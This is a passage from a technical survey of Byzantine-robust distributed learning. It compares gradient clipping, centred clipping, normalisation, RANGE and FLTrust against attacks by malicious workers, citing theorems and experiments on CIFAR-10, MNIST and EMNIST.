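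ARC also ensures that F's output is never longer than the longest honest gradient, a property that Allouah and colleagues call bounded aggregation output. Standard robust rules lack this property. Suppose two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and a Byzantine worker sends (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is longer than either honest vector. ARC first shortens (1, 1) to (0.71, 0.71), so the median becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. If a rule's output can be longer than all its inputs, the server has to clip the output as well, which does not weaken the guarantee.

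Sorting lengths takes little computation compared with rules that measure the distance between every pair of vectors. But the server needs all the lengths before it can set C, so a worker cannot clip its hidden update and prove in a single message that it is short enough, as it can with a fixed limit.

### Accuracy with and without ARC

Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on image classification with four robust rules: the trimmed mean, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several vectors. All workers used momentum, and the server averaged each vector with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule.

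The researchers tested each setting against five attacks: sign-flipping, label-flipping, "mimic" (in which the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker), "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires". In the last two, the attackers retuned the attack's strength at every step to do the most damage. For each attack, the researchers recorded the highest accuracy at any point in training. They reported the lowest of the five figures, averaged over five runs.

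The CIFAR-10 experiment had 16 honest workers and one Byzantine worker. A parameter α controlled how evenly the classes were spread over the honest workers, and smaller values made their data more heterogeneous. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% accuracy at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075.

| Robust rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
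|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

ARC improved every aggregation rule and nearly removed the differences between them. With the geometric median, it closed most of the gap to training without attackers. With 17 workers and f = 1, k is 1, so ARC achieved these gains by shortening one vector per round.

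On MNIST, ARC made little difference when honest workers had fairly similar data and few workers were Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker in 11 and α = 0.1, ARC raised the accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median from below 65% to just under 98%. When each honest worker held images of a single digit, ARC raised accuracy from about 15% to above 85%. Accuracy stayed above 85% with two Byzantine workers, but with three it fell to about 70% for the trimmed mean and lower for the geometric median.

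Clipping helped more when there were many Byzantine workers, as it did when heterogeneity was high. At α = 0.5, it made little difference with up to three Byzantine workers alongside the ten honest ones. With seven, ARC kept accuracy above 80%, while the same rules without clipping fell below 40%.

Recording the highest accuracy during training is generous, because a model that later collapses keeps its best score. The comparison between the two versions of each rule is still fair, since both are measured the same way. The accuracies may be higher than a server would achieve in practice, because the server would not know when to stop training.

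### Why the starting model matters

The bound on κ′ cannot explain these gains, because it allows ARC to be up to three times worse than F alone. Allouah and colleagues attribute them to the bounded output and the starting model.

Suppose that no honest gradient is initially longer than ζ, and that each honest gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Under ARC, a step is no longer than the learning rate γ times the length of the longest honest gradient. The length of the longest honest gradient can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1 + γL per step and e^(γLT) over T steps. Allouah and colleagues make γ inversely proportional to T, so the bound over T steps does not increase with the length of the run. All honest gradients then stay below a fixed length ρ proportional to ζ.

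The limit on gradient length also limits how far the honest workers can disagree. By the (G, B) condition, the spread of their gradients is at most G² + B²ρ² throughout training. After enough steps, the average squared length of ∇L over the run is at most

5κ(G² + B²ρ²)

where κ is the coefficient of F without ARC. This bound is finite for any Byzantine fraction below one half, even above the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²), which assumes nothing about the initial gradients. But κ grows without limit as the fraction approaches one half, and ρ can be very large because it contains an exponential factor.

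Below the breakdown point, the proven improvement is confined to a very narrow range. If f/n = (1 − ξ)/(2 + B²), the error with ARC is at most ξΨ times the general lower bound, where

Ψ = 640 · (1 + 1/B²)² · (1 + B²ρ²/G²)

ARC provably beats the lower bound only if ξΨ is below 1. Ψ is always greater than 640, so f/n must be within 0.16% of the breakdown point. When B = 1, the breakdown point is one third and Ψ exceeds 2,560. Since ξ = (n − 3f)/n is then at least 1/n, no system with 2,560 workers or fewer can meet this condition. The theorem shows that a good starting model can help ARC beat the lower bound, but it does not explain the size of the gains with 11 or 17 workers.

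Allouah and colleagues also tested how the starting model affects ARC. On MNIST, with ten honest workers each holding images of one digit and one Byzantine worker, they multiplied the usual initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. With the usual parameters, ARC improved the trimmed mean's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. ARC's results worsened noticeably at a factor of 4, and at 5 accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC.

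This fits the theory, but training also failed at a factor of 5 without Byzantine workers. The experiment therefore does not show whether a bad start removes ARC's protection against attackers or whether the model cannot learn from that start. At factors up to 3, ARC stayed close to the attack-free result, while the trimmed mean alone remained near 20%.

### Clipping in networks without a server

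Some systems have no server. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours in a network. In the standard method, called gossip, worker i replaces its model xᵢ with

xᵢ − η · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

where the sum runs over its neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection and η sets the size of the step. One Byzantine neighbour can move xᵢ anywhere, just as one Byzantine worker can control a server's average. It can also send different models to different neighbours.

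Worker i can defend itself by clipping the differences xᵢ − xⱼ before adding them up. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) compares several ways to set the clipping threshold. With equal weights and at most b Byzantine neighbours, its practical rule sets the threshold to the length of the 2b-th longest difference, which the worker can compute from what it receives. The paper describes this threshold as the same as ARC's, but for n vectors the two agree only when 2b² is at most n. With n = 15 and b = 4, this rule uses the eighth-longest length and ARC the sixth.

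Other limits depend on information that no worker has. ClippedGossip, an earlier method by He and colleagues, comes with a guarantee for the limit

τ = √((1/b) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²)

where the sum runs over the honest neighbours only. To compute it, worker i would have to know which neighbours are honest, and then it could simply ignore the others. He and colleagues used a different, computable limit in their experiments, but their theory does not cover it.

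Gaucher and colleagues measure each rule by a constant ρ (unrelated to the gradient bound above) such that the squared error of the clipped sum is at most ρb times the weighted sum of the squared honest differences. With a smaller ρ, the network can tolerate more Byzantine workers. If all workers are connected to each other with equal weight, the guarantee holds when the fraction of Byzantine workers is below 1/(2ρ + 1).

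| How worker i treats the differences | Must know who is honest? | ρ | Fraction tolerated, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips at the best limit based on honest neighbours | Yes | 1 | Below 1/3 |
| Clips at the 2b-th longest difference | No | 2 | Below 1/5 |
| Clips at the ClippedGossip limit | Yes | 4 | Below 1/9 |
| Drops the b longest differences | No | 4 | Below 1/9 |

The first rule clips at the largest length that b honest differences still exceed. It tolerates any fraction of Byzantine workers below one third, which is the best possible because no algorithm can guarantee an improvement in such a network once one third of the workers are Byzantine. Clipping can therefore achieve this bound, but it is an open question whether any rule that a worker can actually compute does so.

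In sparse networks, the tolerance depends on how hard it is to cut the honest part of the network in two. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this by pushing two loosely connected halves apart. In an MNIST experiment, the attack disrupted both ClippedGossip, with its computable limit, and the rule that drops the longest differences, but clipping at the 2b-th longest difference withstood it.

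## Clipping the difference from a reference point

Workers in a gossip network clip differences, but a server that clips gradients at a limit C, fixed or adaptive, measures their length from zero. This works poorly when the honest gradients are long and similar. Suppose four honest workers send (10.0, 0.2), (9.8, −0.1), (10.2, 0.1) and (10.0, −0.2), and a Byzantine worker sends (−10, 0). Any limit that leaves the honest gradients unchanged also leaves the Byzantine vector unchanged, and the first coordinate of the average falls from 10 to 6. The honest gradients all lie within 0.23 of their average, while the Byzantine vector lies 20 away from it. If the server knew roughly where the honest gradients lie, it could clip each vector's difference from that point.

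### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call this method centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v and replaces it with

v + (1/n) · Σ min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) · (xᵢ − v)

where the sum runs over all n workers and the radius τ is the greatest length a difference may keep. By default, v is the result of the previous round and the server takes one such step per round. With v = 0, the step is ordinary clipping followed by averaging.

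In the first example, the gradients of the four honest workers average (1.0, 0). Let v = (0.9, 0) and τ = 0.5. The honest gradients are between 0.14 and 0.32 away from v, so their differences from v keep their full length and add up to (0.4, 0). If the fifth worker sends (−100, 0), the server shortens its difference to (−0.5, 0). The five differences add up to (−0.1, 0), and the new v is (0.9, 0) + (−0.1, 0)/5 = (0.88, 0). The result is the same if the fifth worker sends (−1, 0), because that vector is also more than 0.5 from v in the same direction. Clipping from zero at 1.25 gave (0.55, 0) and (0.6, 0) for these two attacks.

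A bad reference point takes several steps to correct. From v = (0, 0), with the same radius, one step brings the first coordinate only to 0.3, because the server shortens the honest differences too. Further steps with the same five gradients bring it to 0.6 and 0.8, and it settles at 0.875, where the honest differences add up to (0.5, 0) and cancel the Byzantine one. If the server takes only one step per round, whatever it cuts off an honest difference remains part of the next difference. This is similar to error feedback, where workers add what clipping removed to their next message.

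The radius determines what kind of average the server computes. If τ is so large that the server shortens nothing, one step gives the plain average, wherever v was. For smaller τ, repeated steps lead to a point where the clipped differences add up to zero. This is the condition for a minimum of Σ h(‖xᵢ − v‖), where

h(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ, and h(r) = τr − τ²/2 if r > τ

The point that minimises this sum is Huber's estimate of location, which Peter Huber introduced for single numbers in 1964. The function h grows quadratically for nearby vectors, like the squared distance that the ordinary average minimises, but only linearly for distant ones, so a distant vector contributes a gradient of length τ however far away it is. Each step of centred clipping is a step of gradient descent on the average of these terms. As τ shrinks towards zero, the minimising point approaches the geometric median.

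### How close the result comes to the honest average

Choosing the radius τ involves a trade-off between two errors. Byzantine workers can shift the result by up to (f/n)·τ per step, so a small radius limits their influence, but it also shortens honest differences. If honest vectors typically lie a distance ρ apart and v lies a distance B from their average, the shortening shifts the result by at most a constant times (ρ² + B²)/τ. The two errors balance when τ² is proportional to (ρ² + B²)·n/f, and the squared error is then proportional to (f/n)·(ρ² + B²). For f/n = 0.1 and B = ρ, the exact formula in the proof gives a radius of about 10.5 times the typical distance between honest vectors.

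Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of this form for f/n up to 0.1. They assume that the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution and that the expected squared distance between any two is at most ρ². After l steps from a starting point v₀, the result vₗ satisfies

E‖vₗ − x̄‖² ≤ 3 · (9.7·f/n)ˡ · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000 · (f/n) · ρ²

where x̄ is the honest average and E denotes the expected value. The first term measures the effect of a bad start. At f/n = 0.05, each step slightly more than halves it, but at f/n = 0.1 each step removes only 3%. If v₀ is already about as close to the average as honest vectors are to one another, a single step is enough.

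The second term, 4,000(f/n)ρ², remains after any number of steps. At f/n = 0.1 it is 400ρ², so the bound allows the result to be 20 times as far from the honest average as honest vectors typically are from each other. No rule can guarantee an error smaller than some constant times (f/n)ρ², so only the constant in the bound can be improved. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, and 4,000 is probably far too large.

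The proof covers a more elaborate procedure than servers would use. In the proof, the server splits the vectors at random, takes repeated steps with two-thirds of them and then one last step with the rest. This makes the last step's starting point statistically independent of the vectors it clips. Karimireddy and colleagues believe that the simple version has a similar guarantee, but they leave analysing it to future work. If workers send momentum, the previous round's result is not an independent starting point, because the old and new vectors contain some of the same gradients.

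The radius also depends on ρ, which the server cannot observe directly. Like clipping at a fixed limit C, centred clipping with a fixed τ is not (f, κ)-robust, because distant Byzantine vectors can keep the result at a distance fτ/(n − f) from the honest vectors even when the honest vectors are all identical.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound for centred clipping that does not treat honest vectors as random. The error is at most a constant times (f/n)^(1/4) times the largest distance between an honest vector and the honest average, again for f/n up to 0.1. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's bound for the trimmed mean, which grows only with the square root of f/n when that fraction is small and holds for any fraction below one half.

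### Small pushes over many rounds

Training can still reach the wrong model when the error in each round is limited, because attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" make small shifts that can add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some error must remain under such attacks if the server ignores which worker sent which vector.

The proof compares two training problems with a single parameter θ. In the all-honest problem, a worker's gradient is usually μθ, but with small probability p it is μθ − σ/√p. The true gradient is the average, μθ − σ√p, so the best model is θ = σ√p/μ. In the attacked problem, honest workers always send μθ, and the best model is θ = 0. Byzantine workers send μθ − σ/√p as often as honest workers would in the all-honest problem.

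With p = f/(6n), f Byzantine workers can do this in every round with a probability of at least one half. The server then receives the same numbers in both problems. If it ignores who sent them, it produces the same model, which must be wrong for at least one problem. The expected loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times (f/n)·σ²/μ. The theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + ln t) for t rounds, so for 1,000 rounds it applies only if there are 32 or more Byzantine workers. It does not cover small systems, although the same attacks succeed there in experiments.

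The theorem covers some rules that keep information from past rounds, although Karimireddy and colleagues describe the rules it covers as lacking memory. Centred clipping keeps the reference point v between rounds, but v carries no information about individual workers, so centred clipping alone cannot avoid the error either.

The two problems differ only in who sends the rare value. In the all-honest problem, different workers send it in different rounds, while in the attacked problem the same few workers always send it. Worker momentum helps distinguish the two cases because it averages each worker's gradients over rounds. The rare values shift every honest worker's average slightly, so those averages stay close together, while the average of a Byzantine worker that sends the rare value every time is far from them.

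This improves the guarantee for any rule whose expected squared error is at most c·(f/n)·ρ². If σ² bounds the variance of a gradient, the rule's squared error settles at no more than 2c·(f/n)·σ²·(1 − β), where β is the momentum parameter. A β close to 1 leaves attackers little room, but the running average then contains older gradients, which become misleading if the model moves quickly. The learning rate therefore has to shrink along with 1 − β. Under this schedule, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

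√((σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n))

which approaches zero as training continues. More workers reduce the 1/n term but not the f/n term.

Momentum helps only if the same workers remain Byzantine throughout training. If different workers could turn Byzantine in each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm. An attacker who can leave and rejoin under a new name has a similar advantage, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

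The guarantee also assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, and an error remains when their data differ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given robustness coefficient, the smallest achievable error grows in proportion to the honest workers' disagreement and to the square root of f/n.

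An example from Dong and colleagues shows why averaging over time cannot remove this error. One honest worker's loss is lowest at σ and another's at −σ, so their average loss is lowest at zero. A Byzantine worker behaves like the worker at σ, which keeps the geometric median there. The average honest loss then exceeds its minimum by σ²/2 in every round, so the total excess grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Dong and colleagues prove that when honest losses are independent draws from one distribution, momentum makes the total excess grow only with the square root of the number of rounds.

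### Testing momentum and the radius

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were Byzantine, or 11 under inner-product manipulation, and even five is twice the fraction that the theorem allows. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all settings, and under the two attacks disguised as gradient noise it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Training on unbalanced data without attackers also succeeded with centred clipping, whereas median-type rules ignored the rarer classes.

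Karimireddy and colleagues also tested radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, with one, three or five steps per round and no momentum. Final accuracy varied so little that they call the method "very stable". But a radius of 1,000 lets five of 25 workers shift the result by up to 200 per step. The attackers in these experiments probably never sent vectors long enough for the server to clip at that radius, which would mean the server was simply averaging. The test therefore offers little evidence that such a large radius would stop a scaling attack.

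### When attackers can predict the reference point

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, argue that centred clipping gives a false sense of security. Attackers can estimate the previous round's result from information that the server gives every worker, so they know roughly where v lies. Clipping limits only the distance from v, so it leaves a harmful vector within the radius unchanged, whatever its direction. A successful attack also moves the reference point for the next round.

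Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits these weaknesses and tested it with five Byzantine workers out of 25. With β = 0.99 and similar data on all workers, it reduced centred clipping's accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it reduced accuracy by only 5% to 7%.

Momentum can help an attack of this kind because it makes the honest vectors change more slowly. Özfatura and colleagues measured how closely the perturbations of "A Little Is Enough" aligned between consecutive rounds, where 1 means the same direction. Alignment rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 at β = 0.99. When they reversed the perturbation every second round, its effect no longer accumulated and training with a trimmed mean converged normally.

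The attack stays within the limit on influence. With a radius of τ = 1, five of 25 workers can shift the result by at most 0.2 per round, but the shifts add up when they keep pointing in the same direction. A smaller radius reduces these shifts but also slows honest learning. At τ = 0.1, with strong momentum and heterogeneous data, centred clipping failed to reach normal accuracy even without attackers. At τ = 10 or more, training was more likely to diverge. These results contradict the earlier finding that the radius hardly matters.

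As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues make the reference point harder to predict. The server ranks the workers by how closely their vectors align with v, splits the ranking into clusters and forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. It then clips each group's average in turn, updating v after each one. Attackers do not know which groups they will be in, or where v will be when the server reaches them. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, this restored accuracy to nearly the attack-free level. But the attacks were designed for other defences, so an attacker who plans for the random groups might do better. The method also weakens when Byzantine workers fall into several clusters, because more than one of them can then end up in the same group.

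### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

If five of 20 workers are Byzantine and the server picks four at random each round, the Byzantine workers form a majority in 3% of rounds and make up at least half of the group in 25%. Without a limit on length, one such round is enough to ruin the model. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) note in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* that earlier theory avoided the problem by requiring at least three times as many participants per round as there are Byzantine workers, which here would mean at least 15 of the 20.

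Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, clips the change in each worker's gradient between rounds. The server keeps an estimate gₜ of the gradient and uses it to move the model from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. Each selected worker i computes its gradient at both models on the same batch of data and sends the difference dᵢ. The server clips these differences, combines them with a robust rule F and updates its estimate:

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + F(clip(d₁), …, clip(dₘ)), with clipping radius λ · ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

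This radius does not depend on the spread of the honest gradients. If an honest gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, setting λ = L leaves all honest differences unchanged. If F's output is never longer than its longest input, then with this λ, gₜ changes by at most L·‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖, even when all m selected workers are Byzantine. As the model settles, its steps become shorter, so attackers can change gₜ less.

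Errors could still build up in gₜ, so in each round, with a small probability p, the server discards the old estimate and requests exact gradients from a larger group of workers. Each worker in the group computes its gradient on all of its data. The group needs more than 2f workers to guarantee an honest majority.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method converges even if the server picks only one worker in ordinary rounds. The error approaches zero if honest workers have identical data, but some error remains otherwise. This result does not contradict the lower bound for rules that ignore which worker sent each message, because that bound assumes workers have only noisy gradients.

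The price is a smaller learning rate. The theorem allows at most 1/(L(1 + √A)), where A includes the term

8(1 − q)(2 + F₀²)/p²

Here q is the probability that the selected group has enough honest workers for the robust rule, and F₀ limits the length of the rule's output relative to its longest input. In the example with 20 workers, q is at most 0.75. With F₀ = 1 and p = 0.2, this term alone is at least 149, so the learning rate cannot exceed about 1/(13L).

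The experiments again used 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, with four selected per round. All workers had the same data for a simple classification task. The Byzantine workers behaved honestly until they formed a majority, then pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model remained stuck there without clipping, but clipping let it converge to the exact solution for every tested value of λ, though more slowly for some values. The clipped method also needed less total computation than an unclipped version in which all workers took part in every round.

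*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) also includes an analysis that does not require full-batch gradients, which take a lot of computation on large datasets.

Malinovsky and colleagues also propose a simpler version for other robust methods. Workers send their usual vectors, and the server clips the difference between each vector and the server's previous estimate, with a radius again proportional to the length of the model's last step. This is centred clipping with a robust rule in place of the average. On heterogeneous MNIST data with worker momentum, it matched or improved on the same rules without clipping. None of the unclipped rules withstood the attack that pushes the model back to its starting point.

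They have no proof for this version. A worker's vector now differs from the server's estimate partly because of gradient noise and differences in data, which don't disappear when the model's steps become short. A radius tied to those steps can therefore clip honest workers' differences that the original method would leave intact.

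## Giving every gradient the same length

Every clipping method needs a limit, whether it is a fixed length C, a rank in the sorted list of lengths or a radius around a reference point. Normalisation needs none. The server divides each vector by its own length and averages the results:

(1/n) · (x₁/‖x₁‖ + … + xₙ/‖xₙ‖)

Each worker contributes a vector of length 1, so f Byzantine workers out of n contribute at most f/n to the average, however long the vectors they send. The average no longer reflects how steep the loss is, so the learning rate sets the scale of the step.

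If C is smaller than the length of every vector the server receives, clipping gives the same result as normalisation, multiplied by C. The methods differ only when some vectors are shorter than C, because normalisation lengthens those vectors and clipping leaves them unchanged. For example, if honest gradients have length 0.1 and C = 1, a Byzantine worker can have ten times the influence of an honest one under clipping, but only the same influence under normalisation.

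If the model already fits a worker's data well, that worker's gradient is close to zero and its direction may be mostly noise, but normalisation lengthens it so that it counts as much as any other. A gradient of exactly zero has no direction, so it cannot be normalised. Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients*, study training with a single source of gradients and skip the step when the gradient is zero. With many workers, the equivalent is to leave the zero vector as it is.

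### Normalising before or after averaging

The server can also combine the vectors first and normalise the result. Every step then has the same length, so no worker can move the model far in a single round. But if the server takes a plain average, one worker can still choose the direction of the step. In the five-worker example, the average with (−100, 0) included is (−19.2, 0), which normalises to (−1, 0), a full step in exactly the wrong direction. Normalising each gradient before averaging gave a step of length 0.59 in the right direction.

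Normalising the combined vector is useful when the rule that produced it already stops Byzantine workers from controlling its direction. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) proposes a method of this kind, ByzSGDnm. Workers send momentum vectors, and the server combines them with a robust rule such as the geometric median, then rescales the output to length 1 before applying the learning rate.

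### How many Byzantine workers equal lengths can withstand

Without a robust rule, equal lengths protect the model only if honest gradients align closely enough with the true gradient ∇L. To calculate how closely, let ρ be the average cosine of the angle between an honest gradient and ∇L. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

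After normalisation, each honest vector's component along ∇L equals its cosine. The honest workers together add (1 − f/n)·ρ to the average's component in that direction. A Byzantine worker does the most harm by sending a vector directly opposed to ∇L, whose component is −1. In the worst case, the average's component along ∇L is

(1 − f/n) · ρ − f/n

This is positive only if

f/n < ρ/(1 + ρ)

When the condition holds, a small enough step lowers the loss whatever the Byzantine workers send. Otherwise, they can cancel or reverse the progress. With ρ = 1, normalisation withstands any Byzantine fraction below 1/2. The limit falls to 1/6 at ρ = 0.2 and to about 1/21 at ρ = 0.05. In the five-worker example, ρ is 0.9875 and f/n is 0.2, so the worst case is 0.8 · 0.9875 − 0.2 = 0.59, as in the table.

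The same calculation shows that clipping tolerates fewer dishonest gradients when its limit C is loose. If all honest gradients have length ℓ, and C is at least ℓ, clipping withstands any fraction of dishonest gradients below ρ/(ρ + C/ℓ). Raising C from ℓ to 2ℓ lowers this threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 for ρ = 1, and from 1/6 to 1/11 for ρ = 0.2. As honest gradients shrink during training, C/ℓ grows, so a fixed limit protects less and less.

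A threshold of the same form appears in the theorem that Turan and colleagues prove for a single source of gradients. In each step, an attacker replaces the gradient with probability p. The loss is convex, and the cosine between the gradient and the direction pointing straight away from the nearest minimum is always at least cos φ. The model converges to a minimum if

p < cos φ/(1 + cos φ)

The theorem concerns how close the model gets to the minimum, so the angle is measured from the direction of the minimum rather than from the true gradient. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, the condition becomes p < 1/(1 + K), where K is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. Fewer than one step in ten can be corrupted at K = 9, and fewer than one in a hundred at K = 99. When K is large, the loss forms a long, narrow valley and the gradient points mostly across it, so even correct gradients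 make slow progress towards the minimum and a few corrupt ones can undo it.

The learning rate also has to shrink during training. Ordinary gradients become shorter near a minimum, but normalised ones do not, so with a constant learning rate the model keeps stepping over the minimum. In the theorem, the learning rate at step t is proportional to 1/t. The expected squared distance from the nearest minimum after T steps is then at most of order (log T)/T.

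### Why larger batches and momentum help

Noise lowers ρ because, in a model with very many parameters, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. If the noise in an honest gradient is r times as long as the true gradient, then ρ is about 1/√(1 + r²). At r = 20, ρ is about 0.05, and one attacker among 21 workers can stop progress.

A batch 16 times as large makes the noise a quarter as long. This reduces r to 5 and raises ρ to about 0.2, so the tolerated fraction rises from 1/21 to about 1/6. Worker momentum with β = 0.9 can do slightly better, since it can divide the noise variance by 19.

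The protection weakens as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise does not. With 10% Byzantine workers, the condition fails once the true gradient shrinks to about 11% of the noise's length. From then on, attackers can prevent further progress. Larger batches and stronger momentum delay this.

Li and colleagues compared the directions of honest workers' vectors without any attack, and their measurements suggest that single gradients can be very noisy. When workers sent one gradient per round, the cosines between workers' gradients varied widely and many were negative, even if the workers had similar data. Updates from several local steps on similar data pointed in almost the same direction, but they agreed less when the data differed.

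These pairwise cosines understate ρ. If the noise is independent between workers, the typical cosine between two honest gradients is ρ², so a value of 0.04 corresponds to ρ = 0.2. Differences between workers' data also lower ρ, and larger batches do not reduce this effect. These differences can bias the normalised average even without an attack.

### The best batch size under attack

With a fixed amount of computation, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. Yang and colleagues ask which batch size is best under this constraint. They consider workers with similar data and a robust rule whose squared error is at most c·f/n times the squared distance between honest vectors. Larger batches bring honest vectors closer together, which matters more when there are more Byzantine workers. The batch size that minimises their bound on the final gradient therefore grows with f/n.

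They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, all using momentum with β = 0.9. Byzantine workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The table gives the final accuracy with the geometric median. The last column is for runs where the server also normalised the median's output.

| Batch size per worker | No attackers | One attacker | Three attackers | Three attackers, output normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
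| 32 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 63.1% | 69.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 87.9% | 70.9% | 83.2% |
| 128 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| 256 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| 512 | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 1,024 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 88.2% |

The smallest batch was the best without attackers but the worst, by more than seven points, with three attackers, and momentum alone did not fix this. The best batch size doubled when the number of attackers rose from one to three. With the coordinate-wise median and centred clipping it quadrupled, whereas the theoretical formula predicts a factor between 1.4 and 2.1 for these numbers of workers, depending on c.

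Normalising the output raised accuracy under this attack for every robust rule and every batch size. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to normalisation's known benefit with large batches, which reduce accuracy even without attackers. This explains only part of the gain, because the largest increase, from 33% to 61%, came with the coordinate-wise median at a batch size of 32, where normalisation made no difference without attackers. Normalisation must also help in another way at small batch sizes, perhaps by limiting how far an attack can move the model in one step.

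Normalisation could not help when a rule's output already pointed in the wrong direction. Under inner-product manipulation, Krum's accuracy was 10% with or without it. When attacking workers sent their true vector multiplied by −10, normalisation changed each rule's best accuracy by less than one percentage point. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues tried eight learning rates and reported results for the one with the best test accuracy. A server under attack could not identify that rate so easily.

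### Filtering over time before normalising

A Byzantine majority can arise in some rounds even if the server uses every worker, because honest workers may temporarily turn Byzantine. *Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2021) studies workers that switch at random between honest and Byzantine behaviour. In each round, an honest worker turns Byzantine with probability p_b and a Byzantine worker recovers with probability p_t. In the long run, a fraction p_b/(p_b + p_t) of workers is Byzantine, but in any single round all of them could be.

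Their method, RANGE, has three steps:

1. For each worker, the server takes the gradients from the last m rounds. In each coordinate, it finds their median, discards a chosen fraction of the values furthest from it and averages the rest.
2. It combines the resulting vectors, one per worker, in the same way.
3. It normalises the combined vector and takes a step of fixed length.

Averaging over time works because a worker that is Byzantine now was probably honest for much of the last m rounds. A longer window makes it less likely that corrupt gradients dominate any worker's history, so the server can discard fewer workers in step 2 and average over more of them, which reduces noise. Normalisation is a safeguard for rounds in which both filters fail and the combined vector could be anything. If the loss is strongly convex, RANGE converges to a neighbourhood of the minimum as long as the probability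 of this failure is below 1/(1 + K), the threshold from the 2020 theorem. For general smooth losses, the failure probability must be below one half.

In a linear regression with ten workers, of whom 20% were Byzantine on average, the model diverged without a window when the server discarded a tenth of the workers' values, but converged when it discarded three-tenths. With a window of 100 rounds, discarding a tenth was enough for the model to converge and gave the best result of all the settings.

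Turan and colleagues also trained a small neural network on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 200 workers. Byzantine workers reversed their gradient and multiplied it by between 5 and 15 before sending it. When 20% of workers were Byzantine on average, RANGE was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than clipping at a fixed length of 10 and 6.3 points more accurate than the coordinate-wise median. At 43%, RANGE was 8.3 points more accurate than clipping, and the median failed. Byzantine workers form a majority in only about 2% of rounds at that level, but each such round can corrupt the median completely.

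These margins do not show how much normalisation contributes, because RANGE also filters twice and the clipping limit came from an earlier study. Turan and colleagues also ran the regression without normalisation, and they use the comparison to argue that RANGE needs it. Normalisation leaves some error even when nobody attacks, because a tiny error in the gradient close to the minimum can greatly change the normalised vector's direction. The remaining error shrinks only with more workers or larger batches.

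RANGE also needs a lot of memory. With a window of 50 rounds and 200 workers, as on EMNIST, the server stores 10,000 gradients. The window helps only if Byzantine workers recover reasonably often. If an attacker controls a worker permanently, every gradient in its history is corrupt, and only step 2 can remove that worker.

### Taking the length and direction from trusted data

A server that holds some clean data of its own can use it to judge the workers. In FLTrust, the method that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe in *FLTrust*, the server collects a small "root dataset" of around 100 correctly labelled examples. In each round, it trains on this dataset just as a worker would and obtains its own update g₀. It then gives each worker's update xᵢ a weight, or trust score,

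wᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, g₀))

where cos denotes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The combined update is

g = Σ wᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) · xᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The server rescales every update to the length of its own update and ignores any that points more than 90° away from it. This lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues argue are more likely to come from honest workers, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones.

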